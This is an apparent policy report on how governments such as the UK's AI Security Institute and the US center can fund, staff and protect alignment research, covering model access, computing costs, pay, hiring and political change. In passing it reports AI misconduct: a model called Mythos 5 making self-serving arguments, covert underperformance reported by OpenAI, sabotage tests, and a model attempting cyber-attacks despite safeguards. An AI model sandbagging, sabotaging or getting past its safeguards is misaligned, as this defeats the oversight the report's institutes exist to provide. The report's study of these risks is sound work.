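But the developers aren't secure enough either. According to Butcher, Irving told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversary country from stealing their models. Developers can't reasonably demand much better protection from an institute than they have themselves. An institute can also call on its government's security agencies, which most universities and charities can't, so security concerns may slightly favour research inside the state. It is often cheaper to leave the weights where they are and bring the researchers to them.

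### A legal right of access

British MPs have worried about access almost since the institute began. In May 2024, the Commons science committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, the report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, placed the lack of statutory powers for model access second in its list of gaps. The EU AI Office already has such a power.

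A law would have to define the access it requires, since a company could satisfy a vague duty by offering the public interface for a few days. For evaluation, the law could require a version of the model without safeguards, its full written reasoning and a minimum number of weeks for testing. Alignment research would need deeper access, but developers would resist a standing right of access to their training systems. Parliament could instead grant deeper access only after specified events. After an incident like the one in July, for example, the institute could demand the relevant training records and permission to fine-tune the model. The institute would also need the right to publish its conclusions, with a limited exception for trade secrets and dangerous details.

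The harder problem is that most of the companies are American. Even the Google DeepMind memorandum was signed by Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. A British law would help against a reluctant developer, but if the US government forbade Anthropic to share a model and the British government required it, the company would very likely obey the US government. It might then have to stop selling in Britain. A legal right of access therefore solves the problem of relying on developers' goodwill much better than it solves the problem that arose in September.

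### Experts inside the companies

One of Andy Burnham's four principles of 30 November is that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. The wording published by the Prime Minister's Office leaves open where those experts would work and who would employ them. They could work inside the companies.

This would suit alignment research well. The weights would stay at the company, so the institute would not have to build a secure facility of its own. A researcher on site could also look at checkpoints and reward schemes that no company would send to London, and ask the engineers what they had changed between two models. After the Mythos 5 incident, a researcher there might have been able to test the institute's suspicion about training instead of recommending that others investigate it.

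The company would still decide which machines the researcher could use and which meetings they could attend. METR's pilot study inside four companies is the closest precedent, but an institute's researcher would need better terms than METR had, including a right to report everything to the institute in confidence, even if the public report left things out. Rotating researchers regularly would also help, because people who spend years in a company's office tend to adopt its view of what is normal.

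Embedding researchers in companies wouldn't avoid American restrictions. The June order applied to foreigners in the United States, so a British researcher working in Anthropic's office would have lost access along with the company's foreign staff. Americans from the US center could have stayed, but they would have needed their government's permission to share their findings with the UK.

A pilot wouldn't need a new law. Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. A developer that accepted could host two or three of the institute's researchers under a contract. The institute should settle what the researchers may publish before they arrive, while it can still refuse to send them.

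## Can a government supply the computing power and the researchers?

The UK institute has £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, promised it another £120 million. If spread over three years, the new money would raise its budget to £106 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing, research and technical standards, and doesn't mention alignment. According to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the same Budget gave £40 million to a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The US center has $10 million (about £7.5 million) for this year, and Canada's institute gets a little over £5 million a year.

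*Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, lists about 200 staff at the UK institute, including more than 100 in technical jobs. *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an AI Safety Institute advertisement from that spring, gives the total as around 250. Either the institute shrank or it counted its staff differently. With 200 staff, £66 million comes to £330,000 per person, which also has to cover computing, offices and grants.

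Developers don't appear to publish what they spend on alignment, and they spend most of their budgets on building and selling AI, so the nonprofit Resolution is a fairer comparison. If its base grant of $108 million had to support 60 people for three years, it would have about £450,000 per person per year. The institute therefore isn't poor by the standards of a well-funded nonprofit, although most of the institute's money pays for work other than alignment.

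### What a share of a supercomputer buys

The AI Security Institute has "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, through the UK's AI Research Resource and a programme to build an even larger supercomputer. That figure covers all of this computing, which the institute shares with other users. DSIT raised one of its budgets by £150.3 million for 2026–27, mainly to expand the AI Research Resource and invest in British AI companies.

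The institute doesn't appear to publish its own share in hours. If it had a tenth of Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, it would get about 4.8 million chip-hours a year. The whole machine supplies about 47.7 million (5,448 chips × 8,760 hours).

Training a model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens therefore takes about 2.1 × 10²² calculations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, around 40 percent of its advertised maximum, the training run takes about 15,000 chip-hours. The table uses the same method, except that the first row assumes a chip can produce 1,000 tokens a second and the fourth uses the total Meta reported.

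| Task | Chip-hours | How often 4.8 million chip-hours would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Running an AI agent through 1,000 tests, at a million tokens each | 280 | 17,000 times |
| Fine-tuning an open model with 70 billion parameters on 300 million tokens | 90 | More than 50,000 times |
| Training a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch | 15,000 | About 320 times |
| Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024 | 31 million | About a seventh of one run |
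| A training run ten times larger than Meta's | 310 million | Less than a fiftieth of one run |

Real projects need more than this because experiments fail and researchers repeat them. But even if every task took ten times as long, the institute could train about 30 small models a year. The run in the last row, a modest guess at the size of a current frontier run, would occupy all of Isambard-AI for six and a half years. At an assumed £2 per chip-hour, it would cost £620 million, more than nine times the institute's present annual budget.

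Chip-hours also don't help an institute test closed models, which run on their developers' computers. The institute needs either free access from the developer or the money to pay for it.

### Research that needs little computing and research that needs a lot

Theoretical work on debate needs almost no computing power. The flattery study needed only enough to send prompts to existing models, and the data-filtering study used models of about the size listed in the third row. A government can easily afford all three.

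Computing power becomes a problem when experiments involve reinforcement learning at full scale. To test the UK institute's suspicion about Mythos 5's training, someone would have to train the same model under several reward schemes. Suppose reinforcement learning accounts for a third of the run in the last row, or about 100 million chip-hours. Comparing four schemes would then take 400 million chip-hours, more than 80 years of the institute's imagined share of Isambard-AI.

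With a model that needs a thousandth as much training, the comparison would take 400,000 chip-hours, about a month of that share. But a model that small might not make Mythos 5's self-serving arguments. The institute could use small models to narrow down the reward schemes, then ask a developer to try the best one in a training run the developer had already planned. Paying for a frontier run just to settle the question would be a poor use of public money.

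An institute that kept to evaluation would also face rising computing costs. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in a cyber-attack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that fails a task on a small budget may succeed when it can make more attempts or reason for longer.

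### If AI agents do more of the research

Automation would move much of the cost of research from salaries to running models. An AI agent that ran continuously and used £10 of computing an hour would cost about £88,000 a year, so 100 of them would cost £8.8 million, compared with £2.5 million for the team of ten experts described earlier. If the agents worked well, the amount of research would depend mostly on how many the institute could afford to run.

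Resolution's founders expect most of their impact to come from successful automation, "which means lots of tokens". They originally set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and were preparing to raise at least ten times more if they could show that many automated investigations worked in parallel. They point out that AI coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, which makes automated experiments feasible, and that models have begun to settle open problems in mathematics. They also think theory should make automation more productive, because a proof can show which ideas are worth testing in an experiment.

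They also wrote in June 2026 that models didn't yet match the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Research needs this judgement, and better results on stated mathematical problems don't show that models have it, because someone has already chosen the problem. Two further risks are the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues warned about and the covert underperformance that OpenAI has reported.

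The number of researchers may therefore still limit how much useful research gets done. Suppose a researcher needs two days to check an agent's result properly. Ten researchers who each work 220 days a year can check 1,100 results a year, whether the agents produce 2,000 or 200,000. Other agents could do some of the checking, but somebody would still have to decide how far to trust them.

Automating alignment research would help governments in one respect, because civil service pay limits don't apply to computing. An institute that couldn't match a developer's salaries could still buy as many tokens. But few finance ministries would be used to a small research body whose computing bill was several times its payroll and might grow tenfold if the work went well.

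Developers might offer to cover part of the cost. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than the institute's new £120 million. The lab will look for biological threats, so its results shouldn't embarrass either company. An alignment programme funded by such credits would be more awkward, because it would depend on the companies whose models the institute tests.

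### Pay

Most researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute earn between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for people with ideas about controlling future AI agents. These salaries are exempt from the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. The top salary combines £74,605 in base pay with a £70,395 "technical allowance", so the exemption nearly doubles what the person would otherwise get. The employer also contributes 28.97 percent of base pay to a pension, which adds another £21,600 at the top of the scale. The institute advertised its director's job at £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior researcher can earn more than the director.

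The institute's pay is generous for the civil service, but developers pay far more. Many of its staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A package worth £1.5 million a year would be ten times the institute's top research salary, a gap that no plausible allowance would close.

The institute seems to know that this is a problem. In a 2026 advertisement for a job working on pay and retention, AISI called both top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. It doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate. Some staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay. If 100 technical staff stayed for two years on average, the institute would have to replace about 50 of them a year.

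High turnover damages long alignment projects more than it does testing. Someone who stays two years has time for dozens of evaluations, or for several studies like the one of Mythos 5, but the theory of debate is still unfinished after eight years.

### Hiring

Leading AI researchers normally expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The civil service usually has to recruit through fair and open competition, which takes longer. The law allows exceptions, and the institute asked the Commission for help in 2024.

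The result was a pilot of "Class Approvals", in which the Commission approves a type of job and how the institute will assess candidates. The institute can then appoint a limited number of people without an open competition for each post. The Commission monitors the appointments and publishes the more senior ones. It expanded the pilot and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

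It is unclear how close the institute has come to hiring in a week. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* describes one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for technical jobs. The Commission also presents exceptions as a way to get scarce skills "for a fixed period", which suits an urgent testing job better than a research programme with no obvious end date.

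The institute can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. Security clearance is slower because the lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco may be unable to see classified material for most of a two-year stay. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that these rules can stop experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. He also says that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and that hiding candidates' names or giving everyone the same panel interview can make unusual technical talent harder to spot.

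At least as far as security clearance is concerned, a government can staff alignment research more easily than tests of models' weapons knowledge, because most alignment research involves no state secrets.

### Why some researchers came anyway

The institute has still recruited people who had good options elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving came from DeepMind, and Jade Leung had led OpenAI's governance team. Xander Davies, an American Harvard graduate who leads a red team at the institute, chose the job over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The New York Times.

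The institute offers researchers early access to models, direct contact with ministers, and research "without product pressure". These cost the Treasury little and seem to have been enough to recruit senior people, though not always to keep them. Irving left for family reasons, so his departure is weak evidence about pay.

More money wouldn't automatically solve the shortage of researchers. Resolution's founders say the lack of experienced researchers is one of the things limiting how much of the existing alignment funding can be spent, and admit that they may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people. If a government doubled its salaries, it might mostly draw researchers away from nonprofits, which would help its institute without adding much alignment research overall.

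### Rules for people who move between developers and government

Hiring from developers creates conflicts of interest, most obviously when recruits own shares in companies that the institute tests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it might soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, ignoring the effect of new shares, a stake worth £100,000 in early 2023 would have grown to more than £22 million. Requiring recruits to sell is sensible, but it can cost them much more than the difference in salary.

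In the United States, federal law generally bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. Ethics rules also usually keep them off matters involving a former employer for a year unless their agency gives permission. At an institute with few experts, these rules could stop the person who best understands a developer's models from helping to test them.

Britain's Business Appointment Rules generally apply for two years after the most senior officials leave government and for one year after others leave. More junior staff need permission to take a new job only in certain circumstances, such as when they have seen commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. The government can impose a waiting period or forbid the person to lobby former colleagues, though it has little power to enforce these conditions once someone has left.

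That example closely fits the institute's staff. Someone who spends two years attacking OpenAI's safeguards and then joins Anthropic knows things about a rival that Anthropic shouldn't learn. Developers may become less willing to share models if they think this will happen often, and they would worry even more about staff who had seen their training records. A long ban on such moves would protect developers but put off recruits who expect to return to industry. A six-month paid waiting period would cost £72,500 for someone on the top research salary, which is reasonable for the few people who see the most sensitive material.

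## Can long research programmes survive political change?

A pre-release test takes a few weeks, so a change of government will rarely interrupt one. A five-year research programme will span at least one election in most democracies, and probably a reorganisation or a new director as well. If an institute has a 20 percent chance each year of a disruption bad enough to break up a team, the chance of such a disruption is about 3 percent during an eight-week test and 67 percent during a five-year programme.

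A long research programme also loses more than evaluation work does if it is cut short. An institute that closes after 30 tests leaves 30 results behind, and another body can reuse its test questions. A half-finished proof about the debate method may be useless to anyone who wasn't working on it. The researchers know which approaches failed and why, but they have probably written little of that down. If they all take unrelated jobs, anyone who resumes the work will have to start again.

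Some alignment research takes only months. The UK institute published its study of Mythos 5 within three months of the incident. Researchers can also stay together after leaving government, as several of the institute's debate researchers did when they moved to the nonprofit Resolution.

### The United States: same tests, three names

The Biden administration announced the US institute in November 2023 and set it up in February 2024. Its early work concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, and AI systems that help to build other AI systems, according to an interview with Christina Knight, a former policy adviser there (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*). In August 2024 it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of that year it had a consortium of more than 290 members and a taskforce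 on national-security testing, according to hey.paris.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI directives within a week of returning to office, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. The staff avoided the mass dismissals that seemed possible that winter. On 3 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

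In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the center was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety. The blog hey.paris was therefore premature in concluding that the institute "collapsed because it existed at executive discretion".

The worse disruption came in 2026, under the same president. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the White House's dislike of Anthropic. But the Commerce Department says it chose someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, then also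 became acting head of the center, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the center still had no permanent leader.

Meanwhile, other agencies were taking over more of the work. In June, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. Officials had the center pause its public reports on models while they worked on it, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In October, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

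| | Lost | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three directors | Christiano and a strong technical team | An acting director who also runs NIST |
| Agreements | The web page describing the 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Early testing of developers' models; joint tests with the UK institute | Google, Microsoft and xAI; the nonprofit OpenMined; the agency that handles much federal purchasing |
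| Research | Regular public reports; published findings on Chinese propaganda | Tests of hacking and weapons-related abilities; work on agent hijacking | Comparisons of Chinese and American models; a study of cheating on tests |

Some reports still came out during the pause. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2 published a week after the first news of the pause. In July the center and the UK institute jointly reported that another model, Kimi K3, had attempted cyber-attacks despite its safeguards. Both models are Chinese, so the center may have more freedom to publish on foreign systems than on American ones.

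Even there, a research priority could lapse while the government that chose it was still in office. In his 2025 AI Action Plan, Trump told the center to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. A year later, in a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited reports that the center had stopped publishing such findings (Khanna, 2026).

The center never had a long alignment programme, so its history is not direct evidence of whether one would have survived. Its tests continued under four directors, including an acting one, because each test is short and the staff knew how to run the next. A five-year project would have needed the support of each of those directors.

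### The United Kingdom: three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak created the UK institute in November 2023 from an existing taskforce, which the government said it was putting on "a permanent footing" (UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Sunak told The New York Times in 2026 that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". His Conservative government lost power eight months after the launch, and Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the institute.

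In February 2025 Starmer's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of the UK AI Safety Institute. He announced the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, along with a new criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. The institute announced its alignment team the following month, although the new name might have led people to expect less alignment research.

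Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and almost immediately abolished the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* explains that science went to the business department and digital government to the culture department. The institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office. Burnham also created an AI taskforce at the centre of government, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI.

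The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, has sharply criticised the break-up. In its *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop writes that such a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including the cost of new computer systems, bringing civil servants' salaries into line, and lost productivity. At the UK institute's present budget, £200 million would pay for three years of its work, although the institute would bear only a small part of such a bill.

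Dunlop also objects to the timing. The department was just over three years old and had only recently got through the trouble of being set up, and everyone had to start again. She also points out that the AI minister has to work across two departments, neither of which runs the digital service. She calls the change a mistake, but her article is about the whole department. The institute may have had an easier time than most of it because it moved as a unit.

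Its published work suggests that it did. The institute completed the Mythos 5 investigation after the move, and the October Budget gave it another £120 million. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reports that Burnham kept Narayan, Starmer's AI minister, and had him attend cabinet. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for founding the institute, which he called "a global asset" (Byrne). The institute's website still placed it in the abolished department that day, a small sign of disorder.

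The UK institute's worst loss of alignment expertise had little to do with political change. Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues announced their plans to leave before Burnham took office, and Irving gave family reasons. An institute can lose researchers even when the government is stable. Britain's record is also a fairly easy test, because all three prime ministers wanted an institute of this kind. Nobody knows how the institute would do under one who didn't.

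### What a founding law can protect

Hey.paris recommends that Australia establish its institute in law, so that a new government can't change its mission just by announcing it. In the United States, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft by a Republican and a Democrat, similarly devotes a section to the center. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the center's present duties into law and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. Transformer argues that a basis in law would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit.

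A law that establishes an institution doesn't necessarily protect the people who serve in it. A US statute requires a National Science Board to oversee the National Science Foundation. In April 2026 Trump reportedly fired every member, according to AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026), leaving a board that still existed in law but had no members. South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the country's institute a role, but the law took effect only in January 2026, which is too recent to be much evidence either way.

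A founding law would help researchers more if it addressed what went wrong in Washington. It could give the director a fixed term, require the government to state its reasons for a dismissal, and require the institute to publish its findings unless it can specify the harm publication would cause. A British government with a majority could still repeal the law, but it would have to defend the repeal in Parliament.

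### Budgets and distance from ministers

The US center depends on money that Congress approves each year. For 2026 it also has half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which Transformer says brings its total to about $15 million. When the loan runs out, the center will lose a third of its money unless something replaces it, so its funding is too uncertain to hire someone to work on a five-year problem.

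In 2024, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and the institute continued after Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister the following year. Both are Liberals, so this wasn't a severe test either. Secure funding also doesn't stop a government from redirecting the work, as the White House did not need to cut the center's budget to stop its reports.

Arm's-length status is meant to address that problem by keeping ministers out of day-to-day decisions. The British research funder ARIA has an unusually strong form of it, because the 2022 law that created it bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years. ARIA was still operating after Burnham abolished its parent department, though no minister is known to have tried to close it. The US center is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but ABC News found that the administration still asked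 the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously to protect current staff.

### Friends in both parties

Cross-party support has worked well in Britain, where no party gains by attacking the institute as the other side's project. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords described the institute as "originally set up by Rishi Sunak and supported by this Government" (Westminster Brief), and the minister had no reason to disagree.

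In the United States the center also has supporters in both parties, but their support has achieved much less. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House in June asking it to let the center publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). Budd thought that the center and the National Security Agency could work together, and that open findings helped American researchers and companies. Khanna sent his letter seven weeks later. Even the White House's science director told Congress that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By November the center still had no permanent director and had not resumed regular reports.

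The difference is probably that Britain's support includes the people who run the government. American legislators can pass a law or withhold money, but letters alone don't bind a president. Support in Congress may also be broad but weak, since few members are likely to fight hard for a center with a budget of $15 million.

### Sharing the cost or giving away the results

If several countries pay for a programme, one hostile government can't end it alone. When the United States left ITER, an international fusion project, in the late 1990s, the remaining partners continued with a cheaper design, and the United States rejoined in 2003. No alignment programme is as large, but the UK's Alignment Project has Canadian and private partners, and its existing grants continued after several of its designers left. The institute has said that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so the partnership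 has done more to protect existing projects than to start new ones.

International agreements are harder to make than national budgets and tend to be slow. A joint fund would suit theoretical work better than investigations of a particular American model, because theoretical work needs few secrets and no access to frontier models.

Publishing research and tools takes fewer resources than any of these remedies, and a later government can't undo it. The UK institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, under an open licence in 2024. hey.paris reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use it, so it would probably stay in use if the institute closed. The founders of Resolution could also build on the research on debate they had published while in government.

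The American pause shows how easily a government can stop new publications, but everything the center released before June 2026 remains useful. However, papers and software leave out most of what a team knows. An institute could preserve more of that knowledge by also publishing failed experiments and unfinished proofs, which researchers seldom do because nobody rewards them for it.

### Would ten years be too long?

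In its letter of 29 November, the UK institute called it "highly uncertain" how far developers' use of AI to build new models would go. If that use produces systems far beyond today's within three years, research done in the last seven years of a ten-year guarantee will come too late.

For people who expect powerful AI within a few years, the near future matters most. The next American president takes office in January 2029, and Britain must hold a general election by August of that year. A three-year commitment made now would run past both dates. It would also leave the institute freer than a longer one would to move researchers from a theory that may take a decade to problems with the models of 2027. A guarantee that tied researchers to the theory could do harm by preventing that move.

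But short timelines make each disruption more damaging. A reorganisation that sets a team back three months uses up 8 percent of a three-year programme and under 3 percent of a ten-year one. Forecasts in this field also vary widely. A sensible compromise would be to guarantee the team's salaries and computing for three to five years and review its research topics each year.

### Companies and donors change course too

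Private funding can be unreliable too. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a four-year effort to align much more capable systems, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. The FTX Future Fund, a donor to AI safety research, collapsed in November 2022, less than a year after its launch, along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Resolution's large grant comes from a single funder, which could decide not to renew it.

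Alignment research isn't necessarily safer outside government. But governments, companies and donors tend to withdraw support for different reasons. A new president might redirect a government team in the same year that a company is expanding its own, and a stock-market crash could ruin a donor without affecting a public budget. A country that cares about one line of research therefore has reason to want at least two teams working on it, with different sources of money.

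### Influence or insulation?

Researchers who are protected from ministers may also be easier for ministers to ignore. The UK institute now briefs the Prime Minister directly and works on the international standards he wants. In SC Magazine UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic says the move to the Cabinet Office gives the institute more direct influence across government. Carter also worries that AI and cyber policy now sit in different departments, although the institute depends on close work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

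Some people make the same argument about the US center's closer ties to the White House, which ABC News reports could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings that the AI industry dislikes. The center lacked influence before those ties. It had only a minor role when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, even though it seems to have tested the model days earlier.

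Closeness isn't the only way to gain influence. When Transformer compared the two bodies in July 2026, it found that the UK institute, while still in an ordinary department, had more say across its government and had found more of the weaknesses that developers listed in their own reports. The institute had more money and staff than the center, and ministers who wanted to hear from it.

Burnham's decision to publish the institute's letter is a good sign for openness, but it was an easy decision because the letter supported what he wanted to say. Deciding to publish would be harder if a finding embarrassed the government, for example by showing that a model it had just bought for the health service deceives its users. The institute has not publicly faced that choice since it moved.

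Testers and incident investigators benefit a lot from being near ministers, who need their results quickly. Researchers working on a ten-year problem benefit less, and urgent requests can use up their time, as Irving found. An institute could keep its advisers in Whitehall and give a few long-term researchers a separate budget, a fixed term and an office far enough away that officials don't drop in with questions.

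## Should an institute fund outside researchers or do the work itself?

Funding outside researchers is another way to protect alignment research from ministers' urgent requests, and the UK institute has done so on a fairly large scale. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund offering £15 million in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute's launch notice lists backers including the Canadian institute, the state funders ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud-computing arm.

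By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI had added £5.6 million, and Microsoft and the Australian institute had also joined. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and paid for 60, or about one in 13 applications. The average is £450,000 per project, though some of the support may come as computing credits. Amazon offered up to £5 million of these, according to CIFAR. At the same average, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects.

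### What the grants pay for

One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and training discourages the checker from pursuing its own aims. The system also tracks where web text came from and how trustworthy it is, which should help it separate facts from opinions. LawZero hopes to show that a system built this way is easier to supervise and less likely to deceive. Readable exchanges help only if they reflect how the system reaches its answers, and Mythos 5's self-serving written arguments are a reason for caution.

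The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to behave as the designer wants. A well-designed auction can make honest bidding profitable. Bergemann and Morris are looking for similar rules for AI systems, including rules about memory. A developer can erase an AI auditor's memory after each job, which an employer can't do with a human auditor, and this might stop the AI from building up a corrupt arrangement with the system it checks.

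Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Training can end in many solutions, and with today's optimisers it is hard to predict which. Their method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers could estimate in advance how likely each kind of solution is. Silverstein and Ganguli want to find out whether this works at a useful scale, and whether they can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones.

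Results are only beginning to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) examines extra training that developers can add between a model's main training and its final adjustments to improve its alignment. OpenAI had published research on the same subject in March, so the Alignment Project, which OpenAI supports, has helped outsiders test an approach that OpenAI is studying. Coefficient Giving also paid for the paper, so it is hard to know whether the work would have happened without the Alignment Project. One paper is too little to judge 60 projects by, and some grants may run for two years, so a fair verdict may have to wait until 2028.

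The second round hasn't happened. In February UK AISI promised to open applications in the summer, and in March the Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date. By August, the project's website said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grant schemes. The institute doesn't appear to have given a reason. It might have changed its plans because Geoffrey Irving and others who could choose and supervise grants had left, because money was short, or because it wanted to see results first.

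### Other public routes

ARIA has a programme more than twice as large, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA originally planned to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, for jobs such as balancing an electricity grid. It set aside £18 million for a single team to do the machine learning, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

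ARIA cancelled that competition in November 2025, close to the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, writes that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he wanted the team to develop would probably arrive anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. A colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

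ARIA has since moved the programme towards cybersecurity and tools that help AI agents write software with a proof that it is correct. Such a proof holds whether or not the AI that wrote the software is aligned, so this work is closer to control than to alignment. Stopping early saved £18 million that the director no longer thought worth spending, but it wasted the time teams had spent preparing bids. An agency that changes course this quickly is better suited to funding a fast-moving field than a mathematical problem that takes ten years.

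Canada's approach is much cheaper. Its institute offered up to C$1 million through CIFAR for Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, about the cost of one average grant.

An institute could also work with research councils, which already have systems for reviewing and paying for research but would still need reviewers who understood alignment. In 2024 the UK institute worked with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK on seed grants of £200,000 for 12 months, according to C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a data-science centre at Cambridge University. The 20 winners studied how to protect the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, rather than how to make models behave as intended.

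### Speed, access and range

Grants are slow to start. The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* promised decisions by 19 November 2025, less than four months after the project's launch. UK AISI announced the winners on 19 February 2026, almost seven months after the launch, though it may have told them earlier. When the institute opened its smaller Challenge Fund for AI security research, it promised results within 12 weeks, according to DSIT (2025). But Contracts Finder (2025) lists an April 2026 start date for a round that closed in August 2025.

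Private funders can also be slow. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* has quarterly deadlines and aims to decide within eight weeks of each one, so a team that just misses a deadline could wait 21 weeks for a decision. An institute's own staff can start the next morning, as they could after the July incident.

Outsiders would also have struggled to investigate that incident because Järviniemi and colleagues worked from the institute's own records of it. In the sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues compared simulated jobs with records of the institute's use of Claude Code. A university could collect similar records from its programmers, but it couldn't easily get an unreleased model. The Alignment Project's computing credits and expert advice help with experiments on available models but don't provide access to unreleased ones.

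The institute could share some secrets with grantees. A model grant agreement from DSIT requires grantees to protect DSIT's confidential information. But wider sharing makes leaks more likely, so work that depends on secrets is better done in-house.

Grants can clearly draw on a wider range of expertise. Few people would leave a chair in economics at Yale for £145,000 a year in London, and the institute probably doesn't need a full-time auction theorist. With the £27 million, it could instead have employed 36 experts for three years at the £250,000 a year each assumed earlier. They would have worked together more easily than 60 scattered teams but almost certainly covered fewer disciplines.

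### What it costs to choose and supervise

The Alignment Project doesn't appear to publish its running costs, so the workloads in this table are invented.

| Task | Assumption | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 800 first applications | Two readers, half an hour each | 107 |
| Helping 101 shortlisted teams revise | Three days per team | 303 |
| Judging 101 full applications | Three reviewers, half a day each | 152 |
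| Total | | 562 |

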